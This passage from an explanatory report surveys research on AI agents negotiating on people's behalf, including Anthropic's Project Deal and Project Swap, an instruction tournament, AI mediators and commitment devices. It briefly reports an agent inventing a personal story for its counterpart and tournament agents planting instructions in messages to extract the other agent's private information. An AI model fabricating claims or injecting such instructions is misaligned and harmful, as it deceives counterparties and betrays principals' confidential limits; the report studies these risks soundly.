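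A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike may reasonably think the price fair, because nothing about the deal shows that another agent would have got $65. The participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, but an ordinary customer would see only one and have even less chance of noticing the loss. Competition between agent providers would then do little to protect people with weak agents, because customers who do not know they are losing money have no reason to switch. Nearly half of the participants (46%) said they would pay for an agent like this.

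### Agents that did not know what people wanted

In the laboratory, researchers can tell an agent exactly what each good is worth to its side, as Erdogan and colleagues did, but a real person has to explain what they value. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well an agent can represent someone after a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books to each other and arranged swaps.

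Each person also ranked ten books by how much they wanted to read them, and the researchers compared this ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but random guessing would get about 50% right.

Errors of this size can spoil a swap even when both agents trade well. Suppose each agent has a 61% chance of being right that its principal would prefer the other book, and the two agents' errors are unrelated. Of the swaps that both agents consider good for their principals, 37% would then benefit both people, 48% would benefit one and hurt the other, and 15% would hurt both. The actual swaps probably went better, since agents would look for books that seemed much more suitable and would be less likely to be wrong about those. Better haggling could not correct the remaining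 errors. Anthropic found that the agents traded well given what they knew, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but a person would have known not to buy a second one. Another agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a person chatting online. The invented story did no harm, but in a larger deal the other side might rely on such a statement.

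The results of Project Swap suggest that a longer interview could help people more than a better negotiator would. A longer interview would also give the agent more information that it could reveal to the other side.

### A tournament of instructions

In Anthropic's markets, the researchers varied the model each agent ran on. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues kept the model the same and let the instructions vary in a tournament inspired by Axelrod's, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations.

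Entrants first practised in a test environment, where they could watch their agents haggle over a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. After seeing the results, entrants could revise their instructions for the final, in which 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a job and the terms of a flat rental. Every agent in the final met every other agent in both roles, so no one could win by being matched with easier opponents.

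The job and rental negotiations involved several issues, so the two sides could increase their total gain by trading concessions. A tenant who cares most about the rent, for example, might accept the landlord's preferred lease length in return for a lower rent. The researchers scored each agent on its own gain, the two sides' combined gain, the impression it made on the other agent and how few messages it needed.

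Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. To see how the style of the instructions affected the results, the researchers had a larger model rate each set from 0 to 100 for warmth and, separately, for dominance, so a set could score high on both. Warm instructions told the agent to be friendly and show understanding toward the other side, and dominant ones told it to be firm and push for its own interests. One researcher independently rated a fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with the model's scores.

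Warm agents did better on all the main measures, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Dominant agents were good at claiming value for themselves, but aggressive ones also caused more impasses. An agent named The Art of the Deal had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. It often drove the other agent away and claimed little value as a result. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for itself and for the two sides together.

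One likely reason for these results is that an agent in the price negotiations earned nothing if it failed to reach a deal. A warm agent could therefore take less from each deal than a ruthless one and still earn more overall by closing more deals. For example, an agent that gains $50 per deal but closes 40% of its negotiations earns an average of $20 per negotiation, while one that gains $35 per deal but closes 80% earns $28. The agents' actual success rates in the chair negotiations ranged from 40% to 86%.

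The overall winner, NegoMate, owed its success mainly to preparation. Its instructions were to work through its goals, the importance of each issue, the other side's likely priorities and its own walk-away point before making any offer. Negotiation books have recommended this for decades, but people rarely do it thoroughly every time, while an agent can repeat it in hundreds of negotiations.

Some agents also put instructions in their messages to try to make the other agent reveal private information. A person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. One agent that used this tactic was among the best at claiming value, although its counterparts were among the least satisfied. Private information protects a principal only if the agent can keep it private, and bargaining theory usually assumes that it can.

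Warmth and success were correlated in the tournament, but warmth may not have caused the success. People chose their own instructions, and someone who thought to tell an agent to listen may also have written better advice in general. Adding warm instructions to randomly chosen agents would test this more directly. The researchers found that agents who expressed thanks, asked questions and used positive language reached more deals, as one would expect if warmth helped keep the other side talking.

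Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round. The researchers could follow 157 people's agents through both rounds, and on average those agents became less warm and more dominant. Competition may have pushed people towards a style that seemed more effective than it was.

Each negotiation was also separate, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge. In repeated dealings a ruthless agent might do even worse, because partners would learn to avoid it. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, since a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating with a cold or disrespectful partner. If so, the stronger side benefits from being polite because the weaker side can leave.

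### Why instructions mattered in one study and not the other

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively seemed to matter little. One participant wanted his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and judged which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from sellers who had asked for it sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference was not statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less.

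An effect that is not statistically significant may still be large. The table shows the main estimates. Its last column gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the published *p*-values. Values outside these ranges fit the data poorly.

| | Estimated effect | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Price when Opus sells instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price when Opus buys instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
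| Price when the buyer asked for aggression | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Chance of a sale when Opus sells | +6.6 points | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
| Chance of a sale when the seller asked for aggression | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |

The experiment may have been too small to detect a saving to buyers of $3 per item from aggressive instructions, even though that would exceed the estimated benefit of using Opus. The estimates for the two models are more precise and rest on random assignment. The aggressive instructions were not randomly assigned, so the people who gave them may have differed in other ways.

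The tournament was much better suited than Anthropic's experiment to detecting the effect of instructions. Its entrants spent days refining their instructions, creating personas that ranged from a therapist to a ruthless dealmaker. Anthropic's volunteers made a few remarks in a short interview, and many probably cared more about a pleasant exchange with colleagues than about getting every dollar they could. The tournament also told each agent to forget everything it knew about negotiation and follow only the entrant's advice, which amplified the effect of differences between instructions. Every agent ran on the same model, so none of the variation could come from differences in ability.

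Detailed advice can apparently change the behaviour of GPT-4o-mini, which otherwise responds little to its situation. In one test by Shah and colleagues, it sold a house at the same price however strong or weak each side was.

The market may also matter. A bad manner could more easily do damage in the tournament, where each agent had one partner at a time and about a third of the negotiations in the final ended without a deal. In Project Deal, an aggressive agent could lose one buyer and try another, and the researchers had not made the market especially competitive.

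Project Swap is a fairer comparison than Project Deal because the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times, changing both the models and the instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. But that result depends on which models and instructions they compared, because the gap between a company's best and smallest models is wide, while two sensible sets of instructions may differ very little. Anthropic acknowledges that its Project Deal finding is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people instructed their agents did affect the results.

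Some instructions change an agent's goals as well as its manner. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience values in the instructions explained most of the variation in how the surplus was split. The asking prices in Project Deal may have worked similarly, though people would also ask more for better items. A principal may gain more by telling the agent what to accept and how long it can wait than by telling it to be tough.

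### People and AI agents in the same games

The tournament involved only AI agents, so it cannot show how people would fare against them. Curhan suggests that people bargaining with AI agents may also do better by being warm, although many assume there is no point in being polite to a machine. The researchers' measure of impressions gives only modest support for applying their findings to people. In a separate set of 228 cases, they compared each person's ratings of a negotiation with those an AI agent gave after reading the same transcript in that person's role. The correlation was 0.58, so the AI ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ones.

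Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared 216 people with several leading language models in the same bargaining games with more than two players. They also tested Bayesian agents, programs designed for the task that use probabilities to decide what to propose. People and language models earned similar total surpluses within their own groups, but the models made more conservative proposals. The Bayesian agents earned the most, although other players frequently rejected their aggressive proposals.

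This seems to contradict the tournament, where driving the other side away hurt an agent's results. The consequences of a refusal could explain the difference. If a player can simply make another proposal next turn, a proposal that brings 10 and succeeds 40% of the time is worth 4 on average, while one that brings 4 and succeeds 90% of the time is worth 3.6. If a refusal ends the talks and the player loses the chance of a good deal, the second proposal may be better.

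People and language models may earn equal amounts when each group bargains within itself but unequal amounts when they bargain with each other. If one group usually proposes cautious terms and the other is more willing to take risks, the cautious group may do well when its members play each other and poorly in a mixed game. Total earnings also don't measure how evenly a group shared its gains.

People may also treat an AI agent differently once they know what it is. In the experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, extortion earned more points than generosity only in long games against people who knew they were playing a computer. A company might therefore gain by telling people they are dealing with a machine, at least in a long relationship. However, the experiment used abstract points and a fixed program, whereas a customer may be able to respond in other ways, such as talking to the agent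 or buying elsewhere.

### Bad deals and who answers for them

An agent can fail its principal by breaking the limits it was given. In experiments by Liang and Xu and by Erdogan and colleagues, some agents did this by agreeing to loss-making deals. Such errors are easy to prevent when the limit is a number. For example, a company could block any purchase above a budget with an automatic check, like the safeguards Erdogan and colleagues used.

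A spending limit or minimum price cannot prevent most of the losses in Project Deal. If the bike's owner would have accepted $35, a sale at $38 met that minimum, even though a stronger agent got $65 from the same buyer. The second snowboard could also have been well within its buyer's budget. Requiring approval before each sale would have let the person reject both deals, and Anthropic says that people should not run agents without any human involvement, as the experiment did. But approval helps only if the person can recognise a bad deal, and the fairness ratings suggest that people often can't. Reviewing deals also takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

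Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make transactions on people's behalf do not exist yet. Who should bear a loss may depend on how it happened. If an agent exceeds a clear budget, it has broken an instruction, and its principal can reasonably expect the provider to have guarded against that. If the agent was just a weaker negotiator, nobody broke a rule, and the other party may not have known that it had the stronger agent. Cancelling every such deal would make agreements unreliable for both sides.

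The case is different when one agent tricks another into revealing its limit or accepting terms that its principal never wanted. In the tournament, people had written those tactics into their agents' instructions, so responsibility was easy to trace. But a company that buys its agent from a provider may not know what the instructions contain, and an agent told only to earn as much as possible could find such a tactic by itself. The losing party would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong, and would then need a record of the messages to prove what happened.

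## Can mediators or binding commitments protect the weaker party?

A record of the messages can help the losing party only after the deal. Mediators and binding commitments can help earlier, by changing what the parties reveal or what they can do to each other. Either can also favour the stronger side.

### What a mediator adds to direct talks

In direct talks, a weak party has good reason to hide its weakness, because the other side can exploit it. The weak party can be more honest with a mediator who hears each side in private and passes on only a recommendation. The clerk in the proof of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem also heard both sides in confidence but could impose a deal, which a mediator between governments usually can't do. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) worked out how much difference the power to impose a deal makes.

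In one model, two sides dispute a prize worth 1. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Suppose war would shrink the prize to 0.8. Two sides of equal strength would each get 0.4 on average by fighting, while a strong side would get 0.7 against a weak one, which would get 0.1. If each side has a 60% chance of being strong, a strong side expects 0.52 from war, so it refuses an equal split, which would give it 0.5.

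The talks must also give weak sides a reason not to pose as strong. In the model, the reason is that talks may collapse when both sides claim to be strong, and a weak side that lied might then have to fight a strong one. The table compares the best result of honest direct talks, in which both sides announce their strength once and at the same time, with the best result a mediator can achieve.

| | Direct talks | Mediator |
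|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 0.7 for the strong side | 0.7 for the strong side in two-thirds of cases, otherwise an equal split |
| Both strong | Equal split in one-sixth of cases, otherwise war | Equal split in four-ninths of cases, otherwise war |
| Overall chance of war | 30% | 20% |
| Weak side's average | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Strong side's average | 0.53 | 0.52 |

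The mediator prevents a third of the wars by sometimes withholding what it knows. A strong side that knew its opponent was weak would reject an equal split, because fighting would be worth 0.7 to it. But the mediator also recommends equal splits to pairs of strong sides, so a strong side that receives this recommendation can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The opponent is weak with probability 1/3, so fighting is worth 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the equal split. Direct talks can't achieve this, because the weak side has already told its opponent that it is weak.

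Admitting weakness therefore hurts a weak side less when only the mediator hears it, and a smaller risk of war is enough to keep weak sides honest. In this example, weak sides get all the benefit of mediation, and strong sides do slightly worse than in direct talks.

An arbitrator who could enforce decisions would do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would give a strong side about 0.63 whenever it faced a weak one, which is the average of the mediator's two recommendations, and the chance of war would still be 20%.

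### What a mediator cannot do

No mediator can make a strong side accept less than it expects from fighting. In the example, the strong side expects 0.52 from fighting and gets exactly that. If everybody already knows which side is strong, the mediator has no secret to keep, and the weak side has to give up at least 0.7 to avoid a war.

Mediation doesn't always improve on direct talks either. With these payoffs, it does so only if the chance that a side is strong is between one-half and two-thirds. Below one-half, direct talks work equally well. Above two-thirds, strong sides accept an equal split without talks, because they will probably face another strong side. The range is wider if war is more destructive. Hörner and colleagues also point out that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for private meetings when the parties were hiding their costs of war rather than their chances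 of winning.

The mediator must also be willing to quit when both sides claim to be strong, and has to do so in five cases out of nine, knowing that war will follow. If it looked for a settlement every time, weak sides would risk less by claiming to be strong, and mediation might work no better than direct talks. This kind of mediation also does little to solve commitment problems, such as those caused by a coming shift in power, because a mediator without enforcement power cannot guarantee that the rising side will keep its promises.

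### AI mediators in disputes

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known test of an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*. Small groups of people wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements intended to win the whole group's support. The group criticised a draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were not bargaining, because nobody gave anything up by endorsing a statement or could hurt the others by rejecting it.

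In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediation in a more hostile setting. Each of 164 people played an online seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two argued over a refund, apologies and the negative reviews they had posted about each other. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none.

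| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Disputes ending in impasse | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The groups were so small that the differences in impasse could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with an AI mediator preventing impasse in 25 out of 100 disputes, or causing it in 11, compared with no mediator.

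The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 before it intervened to 0.18 afterwards. The score did not change significantly after the human mediators' messages. GPT-4.1 produced these scores, which agreed moderately with human ratings for anger but not at all for fear.

The AI mediator also made more concrete suggestions, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage. When the two sides cared most about different issues, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to gain more together than pairs with a human one, but the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.056).

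This experiment did not test the advantage that mediators have in theory. Both kinds of mediator could see from the start how much each side cared about each issue, so the sellers never had to decide whether to confide in them. The mediators also wrote in the same chat as the two parties, whereas the mediator in the model meets each side separately.

In pre-mediation, a mediator prepares each party before they meet, largely through private conversations. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) compared an AI with a human mediator in this role, using a conflict between roommates. The argument for using AI is that there are too few human mediators to meet demand, and an AI can prepare all the parties privately at once.

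### Who instructs the mediator?

Hörner and colleagues assume a mediator that favours neither side and wants only to minimise the chance of war. Governments that mediate often have interests of their own, though single states made up less than a third of the mediators in mediated crises. Bias can occasionally help, because a government is more likely to believe a warning that its rival is strong if the warning comes from an ally. A mediator that cares only about peace would give this warning whether or not it was true, so the government has little reason to believe it.

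An AI mediator's aims depend partly on its instructions. Hale and Gratch told theirs to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. In their barter experiment, Erdogan and colleagues told theirs to maximise the total gain, which could favour an efficient but lopsided deal. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale would have reason to tell its mediator to get a deal every time. Such a mediator could not credibly threaten to quit, and it might press hardest on whichever side gives way more easily.

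A mediator would also have to keep secrets from parties that try to trick it, as some agents tricked each other in the negotiation tournament. The weaker party therefore takes a risk by confiding in a mediator that its opponent chose or can manipulate.

### Programs that read each other's code

A party does not have to trust a mediator if it can check for itself what the other side will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, illustrate the idea with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, played for a single round:

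1. Two copies of CliqueBot recognise each other and cooperate, so each player gets 3.
2. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects against it. That player then gets at most 1.
3. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, so submitting CliqueBot is an equilibrium for both.

This kind of equilibrium is called a program equilibrium. Cooperation normally requires later rounds to punish a defector, but here a program can punish defection in the same round. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

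CliqueBot is fragile, because it defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. Another program, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't find one within a set length. Nobody can exploit it, since it cooperates only when it has a valid proof. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove the same thing about it.

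The resulting deal can still be very unequal, even when both players face the same payoffs and can read each other's code equally well. Suppose player 1's program cooperates 60% of the time if player 2's program always cooperates with it, and otherwise always defects. If player 2 agrees, player 1 averages 3.8 and player 2 averages 1.8. Player 2 would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. If player 2's program defects against every program except player 1's, player 1 cannot gain by changing either, so this is also a program equilibrium.

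In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it. Populations of models with cooperative, deceptive or purely self-interested goals converged to approximate program equilibria.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Programs can also make it safer to reveal private information. A government that reveals its war plans to prove its strength makes those plans less useful, as Japan would have in 1904. In the earlier example, a strong side would get 0.7 by fighting a weak one. If showing its plans would reduce this to 0.5, it keeps them secret, and the other side may refuse to hand over 0.7 to an opponent that could be bluffing.

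Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed conditional disclosure in 2023. The strong side's program reveals the plans only if the other program has already committed not to exploit them and to accept terms that reflect the strength they show. For example, if the two sides agree in advance that proof of strength earns the strong side 0.75 of the prize, the strong side gets more than it could by fighting, and the weak side gets 0.25 instead of 0.1. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that under certain conditions such programs can reach fully efficient agreements without a mediator.

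The weak side is safer from war, but is not entitled to a larger share than its position allows. The method also needs programs that can verify each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents, and that they may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

### Redirecting a threat

Other commitments aim to make threats less harmful when they fail. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business if he stays. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what he really cares about. He tells the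 agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements.

Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead. If the advertisements would have done $1,000 of damage and the agent refuses 40% of the time, Bob's expected loss from carried-out threats falls from $400 to zero. However, he still gives up his market as often as he did without the surrogate goal.

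The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about the money. She also has no strong reason to switch to threats about money, since both threats serve her equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to threats about advertisements, but if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal, she may carry out that harmful threat more often.

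Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal, using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in a business directory. Each scenario had a matching threat to burn money, and a successful method would make the model give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure both worked well, but a simple instruction worked poorly. In the three-step procedure, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the new version without being reminded of the surrogate goal. This procedure also had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly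 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models.

These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and covered only the target's response, so no agent had to choose which threat to make. This matters because carrying out the original threat would have been immoral in 69 of the 101 scenarios. A competitor who would hesitate to spread false rumours may be willing to burn $100. A surrogate goal could therefore lead to more demands by giving people a respectable way to threaten Bob, and he would lose more by giving in to them.

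### Improvements that do not settle who wins

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer called safe Pareto improvements in 2022. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as before, however they would have played it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken:

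| | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 also has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede in the original game, because swerving always gives player 2 more. But the players can agree to use this option and share the 8. In the new game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding agreement determines what they do. For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives 3 of the 8 to player 2.

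A player who expects the other to swerve would refuse to settle for 4 each, because it hopes for 5. The new game doesn't require the players to agree on who would have backed down. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so daring is still worthwhile only if the chance that the other player dares is below one in six. If both play the new game as they would have played the old one, neither can end up worse off. The player who backs down gets 3 instead of 1, and the other still gets 5.

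People might not play both games the same way, since losing 2 is less frightening than losing 9. If they dared more often when they could lose only 2, some of the benefit would disappear. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made such improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate. They first compute the outcome of their original strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to one that is better for both.

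### The race to commit first

All these devices depend on binding commitments, which coercers can use too. In Chicken, a program that always dares works like throwing away the steering wheel. An opponent that can read the program does best by swerving, so being able to read the other side's code can be a disadvantage. In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a race to commit first could lead parties to commit before thinking through the consequences. The 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists commitment problems among seven risk factors, and covers threats and extortion as well as the failure to keep promises.

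A weaker party is likely to lose such a race if its agent is slower or less able to understand the other side's code. It could commit to resist, using a program that swerves for opponents willing to take turns and dares against any that always dares. An opponent that reads this program before committing would get −9 by always daring, so it would do better to share. But if the opponent has already committed to always daring, both crash, so the weaker party also has a reason to commit early.

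Another option is to make the parties submit their commitments at the same time, as in Tennenholtz's game. Neither can then choose a program after seeing the other's, but somebody has to enforce the timing, and the parties may still choose incompatible programs.

Surrogate goals give coercers less reason to race to commit first. If Bob commits never to give in, Alice's threat can't succeed, so she has an incentive to commit to it before he does. If he adopts a surrogate goal instead, her prospects don't change, so she gains nothing by stopping him.

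### Mediators and contracts between language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation between six language models in four games. One was a single-round prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Without any of the methods for encouraging cooperation, all the newer models almost always defected.

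Here a mediator was a published rule that chose moves for players who delegated to it. Such a rule might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates. Contracts changed the payoffs directly. If a lone defector has to transfer 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, and the agents then voted on which to use.

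In the table, 0 is what players would get if everyone defected and 100 is what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| | Average of six models | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 7 | −13 | 13 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59 | 50 | 65 |
| Mediator | 70 | 24 | 85 |
| Contract | 80 | 45 | 114 |

Showing agents the past behaviour of changing partners helped less, with average scores of 23 and 32 in two versions.

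GPT-4o, the weakest model overall, did better with every device than without one. But its gap to Gemini 3 Flash grew from 26 points to 61 with the mediator and 69 with the contract, while it shrank to 15 with repeated rounds. Scores varied a lot between the four games, so differences smaller than these may not be meaningful.

GPT-4o had the same right to propose and vote as the other models, but it did not always use mediators and contracts well. In some cases it recognised that delegating was its best choice, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which better-performing models gradually replaced the others. The average score rose to almost 100 with either mediators or contracts, but against the models that remained, GPT-4o would have scored only 25 with mediators and 37 with contracts.
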